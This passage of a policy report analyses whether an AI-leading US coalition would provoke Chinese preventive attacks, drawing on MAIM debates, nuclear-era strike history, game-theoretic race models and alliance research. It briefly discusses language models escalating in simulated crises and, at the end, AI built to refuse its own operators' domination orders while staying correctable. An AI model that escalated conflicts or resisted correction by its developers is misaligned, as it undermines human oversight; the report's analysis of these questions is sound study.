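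China must then be willing to attack seriously enough to delay American AI by at least six months. Delaney gives this a 60 percent chance if the first claim holds. The main argument that China would attack is the commitment problem, since nothing Washington says before it gains a decisive advantage would bind it afterwards. But China also has reasons to hesitate. Attacks on American soil could lead to nuclear war, and China may prefer to copy American models. Even with a decisive advantage, the United States might decide that overthrowing the Chinese government wasn't worth it.

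China also has no clear line at which it would have to act. The United States could add compute a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Powell describes a related result of Fearon's, in which a state keeps making small demands and its opponent keeps giving way, because each demand leaves the opponent no worse off than fighting would. The two never fight, as long as no single concession suddenly changes the military balance. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter, since Russian pilots do not know exactly what would make NATO shoot them down and so are more careful. Early, limited sabotage could also show Washington where China's limits were.

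Finally, the United States would have to back down, and Delaney again puts the probability of that at 60 percent. Most Americans would presumably rather share the world with China than risk a nuclear war, especially if China accepted limits on its AI too. But the US government might think China was bluffing, or it might spread its own AI training across too many sites for sabotage to stop it.

Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows American AI as its proponents expect. The same estimates imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that someone can find most of the argument plausible and still not expect a stable peace.

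Three RAND analysts, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), are more sceptical. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, their response to the proposal, they argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. They add that each country's intelligence about the other's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and that neither would have an obvious threshold for starting one. One of them restated these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also considers rivals' progress harder to observe than the proposal assumes.

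The objection that there are too many targets is strongest against a plan to cripple a whole AI industry. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument requires only that the projects closest to superintelligence be vulnerable, and those currently depend on a few enormous data centres. The objection about intelligence gathering is harder to answer, because an attacker has to know which of those data centres is running the dangerous project, and when.

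Better security would not necessarily make the coalition safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues would protect models against terrorists without trying to make them secure against a superpower, and would build data centres in remote places so that attacks killed fewer people. That could keep a conflict small, but leaving models exposed to Chinese hackers would also make the coalition's lead easy to steal.

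### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence are true, China has good reason to attack before the United States succeeds. The assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first. Supporters of the coalition rely on these assumptions if they reply that a race is dangerous but losing it would be worse.

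They think the other dangers are also worse under the same assumptions. An advantage over every other state's forces and AI probably requires a sudden leap in capability, which would leave little time to learn to control the AI system. Whoever controlled such a system could also use it to seize power at home.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race avoids a serious risk of war only if the rival is unaware of what is at stake, cannot see how close the leader is to winning, or hopes to win. They dismiss the possibility of an unaware rival because the United States would then have no one to race against. That dismissal is too quick, because American companies build frontier models mainly to sell them, and a government might want a lead in case China became alarmed later. China could also take military AI very seriously without expecting it to be decisive.

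Secrecy offers less protection against attack, since satellites can see the largest data centres. The remaining restraint is a rival's hope of catching up peacefully. China probably has that hope today, because it is close enough behind to have reason to keep competing. Anthropic's proposed lead of 12 to 24 months would give the coalition more time to make its AI safe, but it would also make China less confident of catching up by peaceful means.

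Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries could hold back and would be better off if they did. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* expects 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. It should hold back whenever *q* is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent, so even weak evidence that its rival will hold back is enough.

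That result depends heavily on setting the payoff for winning alone at 2. If winning alone is worth 9, each side needs to be more than 50 percent confident in the other. If it is worth more than 10, racing is better whatever the other side does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy, whereas Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991". Assuming that superintelligence is decisive does not settle their disagreement about what the winner would get.

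*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives the argument some support. In Root's model of the race, growing shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. A government that doubts those dangers would have less reason to cooperate.

Even if two governments preferred restraint, each would need to be able to check that the other was keeping to it. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres and should look different from ordinary commercial AI. They rely partly on earlier work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is not used throughout the economy. In an essay for Perry World House, Vaynman and Volpe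 conclude that AI meets neither condition. An inspector might not be able to tell whether chips were training a superintelligence or a commercial chatbot.

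## What the record says about preventive attacks

Governments that feared a rival's new weapon have usually waited rather than attacked, although a declining state may have good reason to attack a rising one. Those that attacked mostly chose states much weaker than themselves. An AI coalition would be strong, spread over several continents and led by a nuclear power, and few governments have planned a preventive attack on such an opponent.

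### Who attacks nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes offer the closest comparison, because a bomb changes the balance of power suddenly but takes years to build, which gives rivals time to act. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen cases since 1941 of states targeting nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Many of these attacks came during wars that had started for other reasons. Allied commandos and bombers hit a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1943, and Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr during their war in the 1980s.

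Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking if the two had fought each other before, if the one developing nuclear technology was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies were far apart. In their statistical model, past fighting has a coefficient of 2.85 with a standard error of 1.01, where a coefficient of zero would mean no effect. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 when they reran Fuhrmann and Kreps' data and code. The true value could plausibly lie between about 0.9 and 4.8, so past fighting clearly matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

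China and the United States fought each other in Korea, and their foreign policies are far apart today, so two of the three conditions would hold whichever side was considering an attack. The remaining condition, that the target is an autocracy, would hold if the coalition were considering an attack on China, but not if China were considering an attack on the United States.

In an earlier version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attackers. None of the targets had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, which makes the finding less alarming for a coalition that relies on deterrence. There are also exceptions, such as India, which considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and dropped the idea partly because Pakistan could have bombed Indian reactors in return.

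### Six decisions

| Possible attacker and target | Shift the attacker feared | How the target could retaliate | Role of allies | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–50 | End of the American nuclear monopoly | Invade Western Europe | America's allies lay in the Red Army's path | No |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | A small arsenal and more Chinese influence in Asia | Attack Taiwan or other neighbours | Moscow would not help, though Taiwan was keen | No |
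| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | A growing arsenal across a disputed border | A huge army and a few nuclear weapons | Washington signalled its disapproval | No |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | End of Israel's regional monopoly | Very little, while fighting Iran | Washington condemned the raid | Yes |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | End of Israel's regional monopoly | Missiles, some with chemical warheads | Washington knew of the reactor but would not bomb it | Yes |
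| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | An Iranian bomb | Missiles and weakened partner militias | The United States joined the attack | Yes |

General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Harry Truman's government never came close to doing this. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that even an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not seriously impair the Red Army's ability to advance into Western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore have responded to a preventive attack by invading the allies the United States was promising to defend.

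American intelligence also misjudged when the Soviet Union would get an atomic bomb. The CIA thought it would most likely have one by mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came in August 1949, so a president who had planned to strike at the last moment would have waited too long.

The Soviet Union's position was closer to China's today. Stalin faced a hostile group of states led by the United States, which alone had the atomic bomb. His forces could not reach the American factories, so he had spies steal the design while his own scientists built a copy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, supplied much of the design.

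John F. Kennedy seriously considered attacking China to stop its nuclear programme. In July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman sounded out Nikita Khrushchev about stopping the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study the next year judged that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance enough to justify an unprovoked attack, and that an attack would only delay the programme. On 15 September 1964 Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it alone. China tested one a month later. The bomb contained enriched uranium rather than the plutonium American analysts had expected, so bombing the plant that worried them most would not have prevented the test.

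The Soviet leadership's threats against China in 1969 are the nearest thing to a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed state. After deadly clashes on the Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow struck Chinese nuclear sites. The Nixon administration signaled that it would be deeply concerned. China agreed to talks that autumn, and the Soviet Union did not attack. Some think the threat was a bluff, and others think China's few bombs had already begun to deter Moscow. The outcome is consistent with both views.

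In 1979 saboteurs, probably Israeli, blew up parts for Iraq's Osirak reactor in a French warehouse before France could ship them. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981. Scholars still dispute whether this slowed Saddam Hussein's nuclear programme. The political scientist Richard Betts calls the belief that it did "the Osirak fallacy", because Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 war. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, and Bashar al-Assad did not retaliate, perhaps because Israel stayed silent and let him deny that he had lost anything.

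In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran for 12 days, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites with weapons Israel did not have. Iran fired more than 500 missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and attacked an American air base in Qatar. In an early assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the damage had delayed the nuclear programme by a few months. In July the Pentagon raised the estimate to as much as two years. Inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, the United States and Israel attacked again.

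The attackers were stronger than their targets, and even they gained time without being sure how much. A delay of eight months would be valuable to China, since the American lead in AI models is now about that long. But China, like them, would have to expect to repeat the attack, and its opponent could do it far more harm than Iran did to Israel.

### A strong target with weak spots

Strength has not always protected a coalition from attack. In the summer of 1941 the United States, Britain and the Dutch cut off most of Japan's oil to punish its expansion in Asia. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70 percent of American naval strength that year to about 30 percent by 1944. Many of Japan's leaders knew it was the weaker side, but they thought waiting was worse. Japan attacked in December, hoping early victories would bring a negotiated peace.

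In 1941, Japan attacked a group of states that were denying it oil and were about to become much stronger. An AI coalition would be in a similar position toward China. The main difference is nuclear weapons, which would let the United States destroy China even after losing the first battle. China can also do without the best American chips for much longer than Japan could do without oil.

Nuclear weapons deter some attacks better than others. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 even though it probably had nuclear weapons. They wanted to regain territory they had lost six years earlier and did not threaten Israel's existence. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia in trucks to destroy bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. Ukraine was already at war, so it had less to lose than China would have in peacetime, but it showed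 that a state without nuclear weapons could hit valuable targets deep inside a state that has thousands of them.

The coalition's data centres outside the United States are even more exposed. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain despite America's nuclear arsenal. Iran was retaliating, which fits the older pattern of wartime attacks on nuclear sites. If China and the United States fought over Taiwan, China might also aim to slow American AI, even if that had not been a reason for the war.

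An AI project would also recover from an attack more easily than a reactor. Osirak was a single building full of French equipment that Iraq could not replace. A developer can copy a model's weights to another site in hours if it has the chips there to run them. Bombing a data centre would not destroy what the engineers have learned. Stealing the weights, by contrast, would help China even if it did not slow the coalition.

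### Burdette and Demelash's four variables

Burdette and Demelash used earlier research on preventive war to work out what would make leaders attack over AGI. Their framework has four variables.

The speed of an expected shift in power matters as well as its size, as in the bargaining model. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind can hope to catch up. Import AI quotes a finding that the danger of preventive attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they think whoever gets it first will keep the benefits. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives a reason to doubt that the military advantage would be decisive. Armies adapt to each other, and even a perfect intelligence would face many of the obstacles that make decisive victories between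 great powers rare. Policymakers who accepted that argument would see less reason to attack.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which also draws on the history of nuclear proliferation, points out that uncertainty about the shift might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and date are unclear. Truman and Johnson waited under that kind of uncertainty, but neither believed that a rival's first bomb would end the contest.

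Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that progress does not depend on a few vulnerable ones. Suppose an attacker has a 60 percent chance of disabling any given site. A project at a single site then has a 40 percent chance of surviving. If the project has five sites and can continue with any two, its chance rises to about 66 percent, because the attacker has to disable at least four. This assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. Hackers could disable all five sites together by exploiting a flaw in shared software, so dispersal is a better defence against missiles than against hackers.

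The dangers of attacking the coalition include retaliation, lost trade and nuclear war. An attacker has much more to fear from the coalition than from any of the bombed countries in the table. Hidden sabotage is less dangerous for the attacker than a missile strike, so it remains possible even when an open attack is unthinkable.

**Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A leader who expects to fight eventually, or to face unbearable demands from a stronger rival, has less to lose by fighting now. Whether conflict seems inevitable depends heavily on what the coalition says about itself. In September 2026, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins 2026) reported that the CNAS analyst Jacob Stokes had proposed considering strikes on Chinese data centres. Stokes also wanted American agencies to weigh the risk of a general war. A Chinese official who saw only the headline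 might conclude that the Americans were already planning a general war.

Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They consider an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI relatively more likely than an attack to prevent one, and they kept this judgement in the later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. On this view, if the coalition got AGI first, it would be more likely to attack than its rivals would.

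The nuclear record gives this judgement some support. Israel was protecting a monopoly when it bombed Iraq and Syria, but the United States had a worldwide monopoly in the 1940s and let it end. A coalition with AGI might think it could attack more safely than Truman could, and it would be right if its AI could disable Chinese networks and defences. Allies who worry about entrapment should therefore ask what the leader plans to do after it wins, as well as whether China will attack before then.

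### Models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave attacks out altogether and look at the decision to race. Two countries each choose a normal pace of development or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI. It gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerated, both also lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. Two countries at the same pace have equal chances, while a country that keeps the normal pace against an accelerating rival wins with a probability of only *x*. Each does best by accelerating, whatever the other does, if

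(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3. The left side is then 0.2 × 60, or 12. The table shows what a country can expect when the shared cost is below or above 12.

| Choices | Expected payoff if *c* is 8 | Expected payoff if *c* is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 62 |
| Both accelerate | 62 | 50 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 50 | 38 |

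When *c* is 8, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get 62, though each would get 70 if both held back. When *c* is 20, they are in the kind of trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, but a country should hold back only if it is more than 60 percent confident that its rival will too. The threshold in Katzke and Futerman's illustration is 11 percent.

Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds, with a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive in the current round. In the meantime each country earns *C* per round if both keep the normal pace and *F* if it accelerates alone. If countries choose a pace once and stick to it, restraint holds when

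((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

With *c* at 8, the normal pace has to yield only 0.44 more per round than accelerating if there is a 90 percent chance that AGI does not arrive, but 4 more if that chance falls to 50 percent. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer, which is worrying if the latest forecasts are right. As with technology denial, the threat of punishment can help if each country can detect cheating.

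The model assumes that the two countries are identical and agree about the risks, but one has seven times as much compute as the other, and American and Chinese officials may estimate *c* very differently. In the model, a losing country also has no option except to accelerate, though sabotage might suit it better.

Root adds that option. In the one-shot version of his model, cooperation between the United States and China brings the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. He then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might follow a breakthrough, and each makes the situation less stable. His result for repeated play differs from those of the chip-denial example and Abraham and colleagues' model, in which a long enough future can sustain restraint. This disagreement is a reason not to treat either result as a forecast.

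*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) uses the same tools to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Such models can help identify which belief would have to change before a government changed its behaviour, but they cannot show what Chinese leaders believe.

### What happens when people, or machines, play the game

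Simulated crises can put players in the position of a government that is losing the AI race. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about that race, teams usually represent leading technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. Its developers based their findings on facilitators' memories of 43 games played over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". In the games, disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

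War games in which players sometimes launch preventive attacks don't show how likely such attacks are in reality. The organisers chose the scenario, the players knew that transformative AI was coming, and nobody's city was at risk. Real leaders would be less sure about the technology and more afraid of war, and both should make them more cautious. War games are more useful for revealing moves that planners had overlooked. In September 1964, the month when Johnson decided not to attack China, American officials played a war game called Sigma II in which bombing North Vietnam failed to break its will to fight. The United States began a sustained bombing campaign the following March, and it failed in much the same way.

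Researchers increasingly let language models play instead, because the models can run a scenario many times at little cost. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, used AI players for two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. When a model escalates, the cause could be its training, its instructions or the rules of the game. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that such games should not inform policy without a safety case that others can audit. Language models may both choose a player's moves and determine their effects. If the model acting as referee exaggerates the effect of a cyberattack, the players may respond to a crisis that the attack would not have caused. Matlin would use the games to test AI systems that might one day advise commanders, which seems a better use than predicting whether China would go to war.

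### From spying to open war

The evidence suggests that espionage is the most likely form of preventive action, and some is already happening. Espionage helped the Soviet Union end the American nuclear monopoly. It is inexpensive, and it narrows a rival's lead without destroying anything. Copying a model by using its public service is even less risky. As long as China can keep up in these ways, it has little reason to do anything more dangerous.

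*Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann, defines an attack as state-sanctioned force against facilities with the aim of delaying a bomb. A count based on that definition leaves out the killing of scientists and may miss deniable sabotage that no government has admitted. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel probably built, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them within months and later hit American banks with cyberattacks, but no war followed. China would probably choose similar sabotage if spying no longer let it keep pace. It might target a supplier or a host country rather than a site in the United States, as saboteurs did when they hit parts for Iraq's Osirak reactor in France.

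An open missile or bomb attack on a coalition data centre is unlikely in peacetime. It becomes much more likely once a war has begun over something else, and sites in Taiwan, Japan or the Gulf would be easier targets than those in Texas.

A surprise attack on the American mainland purely to stop an AI project is the least likely of all. No state has ever launched a preventive war against a nuclear power's homeland. For China to be the first, its leaders would have to believe that the coalition was about to gain a lasting and decisive advantage, that it would use that advantage to destroy them, and that an attack could prevent this without starting a nuclear war. Japan's leaders in 1941 held beliefs similar to the first two and gambled on a version of the third.

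## Whether a coalition deters or provokes rivals, and how it could reassure them

The coalition's actions would influence whether China's leaders came to believe, as Japan's did in 1941, that waiting was more dangerous than attacking. A promise by its members to fight for one another would make an attack look more dangerous to Beijing. But it would also make the coalition look stronger and more hostile, so waiting might look more dangerous too.

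### When defence looks like attack

Deterrence discourages an attack by making the attacker expect to fail or to suffer for it. A security dilemma arises when one state takes steps to protect itself and another, unsure of their purpose, feels threatened and arms in response. Both can end up less safe even though neither wanted a fight. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Military AI could meet both conditions. A model that finds software flaws can help a country repair its own networks or break into someone else's.

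In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced a programme to shoot down ballistic missiles. He called it defensive, but Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first and then use it to stop the surviving Soviet missiles. Reagan offered to share the technology. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, because the Americans would not even share oil equipment or dairy machinery. Chinese leaders could similarly doubt a coalition that promises China the benefits of AI later but refuses to sell it chips now.

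### Whether defence pacts prevent attacks

Jesse Johnson and Ashley Leeds studied defence pacts around the world from 1816 to 2001. They found that joining a pact made a country less likely to be attacked and no more likely to start an attack (*Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace*, 2011). They counted only pacts that could have influenced the potential attacker, leaving out, for example, secret pacts and those that did not apply to that attacker (Williams, *Alliances and War*, 2026).

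Leeds also worked on a later study of which allies deter best. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) reports that states were 25 percent less likely to start a dispute with a country whose allies were strong than with one whose allies were of average strength, and 31 percent less likely if the allies' foreign policies were unusually close to that country's own. Agreement on foreign policy may therefore help an AI coalition deter rivals about as much as its strength does.

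Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, challenged the idea that alliances deter conflict. They divided history into ten-year windows, recorded whether a state formed a defensive alliance in year five, and compared how often it was in conflict before and after. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015), new alliances were associated with more militarised disputes and more wars between 1816 and 1945, and with fewer disputes but no fewer wars from 1945 to 2000. Kenwick and colleagues see these results as support for the "steps to war" theory, in which alliances make opponents feel threatened and act more aggressively.

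States often look for allies because danger is rising, so it is hard to judge an alliance's effect by comparing the risk of attack before and after it forms. Suppose a neighbour's rearmament would raise a state's yearly risk of attack from 4 to 10 percent, and a new alliance holds it at 7 percent. The risk has risen since the alliance formed, but it would have risen more without the alliance. Kenwick and colleagues tried to correct for this problem but acknowledged that they had not fully solved it.

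Leeds and Johnson (2017) replied in *Theory, data, and deterrence* that they had adopted many of the critics' changes and still found that defence pacts deterred conflict. They argued that the one change that reversed the result might suit a test of the steps-to-war theory but not a test of deterrence. They also accepted that both theories could be partly right. For instance, a pact might prevent an attack this year and still push rivals into an alliance of their own.

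James Morrow reanalysed data from both sides of the debate in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* and found signs that alliances deter when the two sides have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke only when they do not. If this is right, a firmer American promise to defend Japan against China would probably deter, while a new Dutch or Chilean promise to fight China might provoke. The evidence is fragile, though. A simple test by Williams on data from 1816 to 2014 found no significant effect in either direction, perhaps because it combined pacts that deter with pacts that provoke.

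An unreliable alliance invites disputes, but Johnson and Wolford (2022) argue in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* that its members then tend to make concessions rather than risk war. China might therefore often test the resolve of a divided AI coalition and win concessions without fighting.

### Why a group that seeks superiority is different

Most of this evidence concerns pacts that promise to defend what their members already have. The coalition in Amodei's 2024 proposal had a more ambitious aim, to become so strong that opponents would give up the contest.

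Benson (2011), in *Unpacking Alliances*, sorted 319 alliance commitments made between 1816 and 2000 into deterrent ones, meant to stop an opponent from doing something, and compellent ones, meant to force it to change. Outsiders were 18 percent less likely to start a conflict with a state whose pact applied only if the opponent attacked. States in compellent pacts that promised support however a war began, such as the 1939 Pact of Steel between Germany and Italy, were 249 percent more likely to start a conflict. States already planning aggression are more likely to sign such pacts, so the pacts may not have caused most of that increase.

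Benson also found that deterrent pacts that let members strike first if they expect an attack could make violent attacks on those members more likely. He quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling's explanation that an enemy who expects you to attack anyway has more reason to act, and to act sooner.

Pax Silica fits none of Benson's categories, because its members have not promised to fight. If they promised to defend one another after an attack, they would have the kind of pact with the best record. If they also claimed a right to disable Chinese data centres in advance, as Jacob Stokes has suggested the United States should consider, they would have a kind of pact that provokes rivals. Many existing American treaties deter less than they appear to, because they leave the decision to fight to each country's constitutional processes, and Benson found no sign that pacts with such escape clauses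 deter violent attacks.

A strong new alliance shifts power, so the theory of preventive war suggests that rivals should often attack to stop one from forming. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, looked at wars between 1817 and 2007 and found little evidence of this. Their model offers an explanation. Two states try in each period to complete an alliance and succeed with probability *r*. Their rival would get *w* from a war before the alliance is complete, and *D* less from a war afterwards. As before, δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 next period. The allies can buy the rival's patience with concessions as long as

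*r* × *D* ≤ (1 − δ)(1 − *w*)/δ.

With *w* = 0.4, *D* = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, concessions keep the peace if *r* is no higher than one-third. Above that, the rival attacks unless the allies succeed at the first attempt, so the chance of war is 1 − *r*. This chance jumps from zero to about 67 percent just above the threshold, then falls to 10 percent when *r* is 90 percent. The allies can therefore avoid war by moving slowly, or gamble on finishing before the rival can react.

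NATO expanded gradually in 1990, when a reunified Germany brought the former East Germany into the alliance. Moscow received large loans, limits on NATO's forces and time to withdraw its own troops. China shelled Kinmen in September 1954. According to Benson and Smith, many scholars think it did so to prevent a defence treaty between the United States and Taiwan, which the two governments signed that December.

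An AI coalition would find both routes difficult. In the model, a coalition should be generous to rivals while it is still forming, but technology denial withholds chips from China during that period. Finishing quickly helps in the model because an attack cannot undo a completed alliance, but an AI coalition's data centres would remain vulnerable long after its members had signed.

### How partners change a leader's threats

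In *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, the political scientist Scott Wolford defines a coalition more narrowly than this report has so far, as states that jointly threaten or use force in a particular crisis. He finds that crises involving coalitions are more likely to become wars, and to draw in other countries, than crises in which states act alone. The coalitions' greater military power does not fully explain the difference.

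Part of Wolford's explanation is that partners want to limit the burden of a war on themselves. In *Weak Threats Outweigh Strong Allies*, Wolford gives the example of a leader who prepares a bombing campaign instead of an invasion to keep a partner on board. The opponent may take the modest threat as a sign that the leader is not serious, and refuse to give way. When NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, Bill Clinton said he did not intend to send ground troops to fight, partly because several allies opposed it, and Slobodan Milošević held out for 78 days.

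In Wolford's model, partners make this kind of misjudged war more likely against weak opponents. Against strong ones they can make war less likely, because a leader who needs their support is less tempted to bluff. China is a strong opponent, so cautious allies could help by discouraging Washington from making threats it does not mean to carry out. But they could also make its sincere threats less clear. If the United States wanted to warn China against sabotaging data centres, but its allies would agree only to mention sanctions, Beijing might conclude that sabotage was safe. Wolford (2014), in *Showing Restraint, Signaling Resolve*, notes that a determined leader can show resolve by acting without partners, but an American government that did this would also reveal to Beijing that the coalition was divided.

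In *Durability, Balancing, and Conflict Expansion* (2015), Wolford observes that a coalition at war can make third parties fear for their own future. Whether they join the other side depends partly on how long they expect the coalition to last after it wins. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 included Syria and had a limited aim, so few outsiders had reason to fear being its next target. A coalition that hopes for an "eternal 1991" tells outsiders that it intends to last. The better it holds together, the more reason nervous outsiders have to seek protection elsewhere, for example in the AI organisation that China leads.

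Keeping the coalition's membership secret would not solve this problem. An essay in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs points out that a coalition can deter challengers only if they guess correctly who is in it. That is difficult with Pax Silica, because nobody knows which of its 25 signatories would help the others in a war.

### Paying to be believed

Restraint is a strategy of showing rivals that the holder of superior AI would not use it to threaten their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make this believable even if it had a decisive strategic advantage. It argues that restraint would serve American interests because a preventive war would be terrible for the United States even if it won.

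A government may have to back its promises with costly signals to be believed. The paper compares four kinds. A government ties its hands when it arranges to suffer for breaking its word, for example by making a public pledge that voters would punish it for abandoning. It bears sunk costs now and instalment costs in the future, whether or not it keeps its promise. A reducible cost works like a deposit that the government recovers by keeping its promise.

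To see the difference, suppose that an aggressive leader would gain 50 from dominating China and that the signal costs 60.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Result if it dominates | Result if it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | −10 | 0 |
| Sunk | Now, in any case | −10 | −60 |
| Instalment | Later, in any case | −10 | −60 |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund for keeping its promise | −10 | 0 |

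Tied hands and deposits can restrain even an aggressive leader if the penalty for domination is larger than the gain. In that case, China doesn't need to know whether the leader is aggressive. Under sunk and instalment costs, an aggressive leader is still better off dominating, because it bears those costs whether or not it does so.

Sunk costs could even mislead rivals, because an aggressive leader may be willing to spend more than a peaceful one to avoid a preventive war. Suppose the war would cause either leader losses worth 30 and would also deprive an aggressive leader of the chance to gain 50. A peaceful leader would spend up to 30 to avoid the war and an aggressive leader up to 80, so only the aggressive leader would spend an amount between 30 and 80.

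All four signals face what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that looks enormous today may mean little to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Other states might no longer be able to punish it, and American voters might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy.

Intentions can also change, which the paper calls the type shift problem. Voters may elect someone more aggressive, or a president who meant to hold back may be tempted by total victory once it is within reach. In the paper's model, where an attack always prevents American domination, a rival refrains from attacking only if the chance of such a change is no higher than its loss from war divided by its loss from domination. If domination would be ten times as bad for China as war, China would attack if that chance were above 10 percent.

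Reassurance can still prevent an attack without convincing a rival that the coalition is harmless, because the rival is also unsure whether AI can deliver a decisive advantage and whether the coalition would get it. Suppose China sees a 50 percent chance that AI can deliver such an advantage, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 50 percent chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the Chinese government. The combined probability is 15 percent, which in this example is high enough for China to attack. If reassurance lowers the last estimate to 30 percent, the combined probability falls to 9 percent and China waits.

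### Removing the option to attack

A stronger promise, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make the attack impossible. The United States could build AI that lacks the abilities needed to dominate other countries, or that has them but refuses to use them, even if its operators ask.

Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. China would also have to be sure that no model was hidden in an unknown data centre. Even a system that always obeyed its limits might invent a technology that people could turn into a weapon without its help, or help build a successor without the same limits. Making the limits permanent would also be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong.

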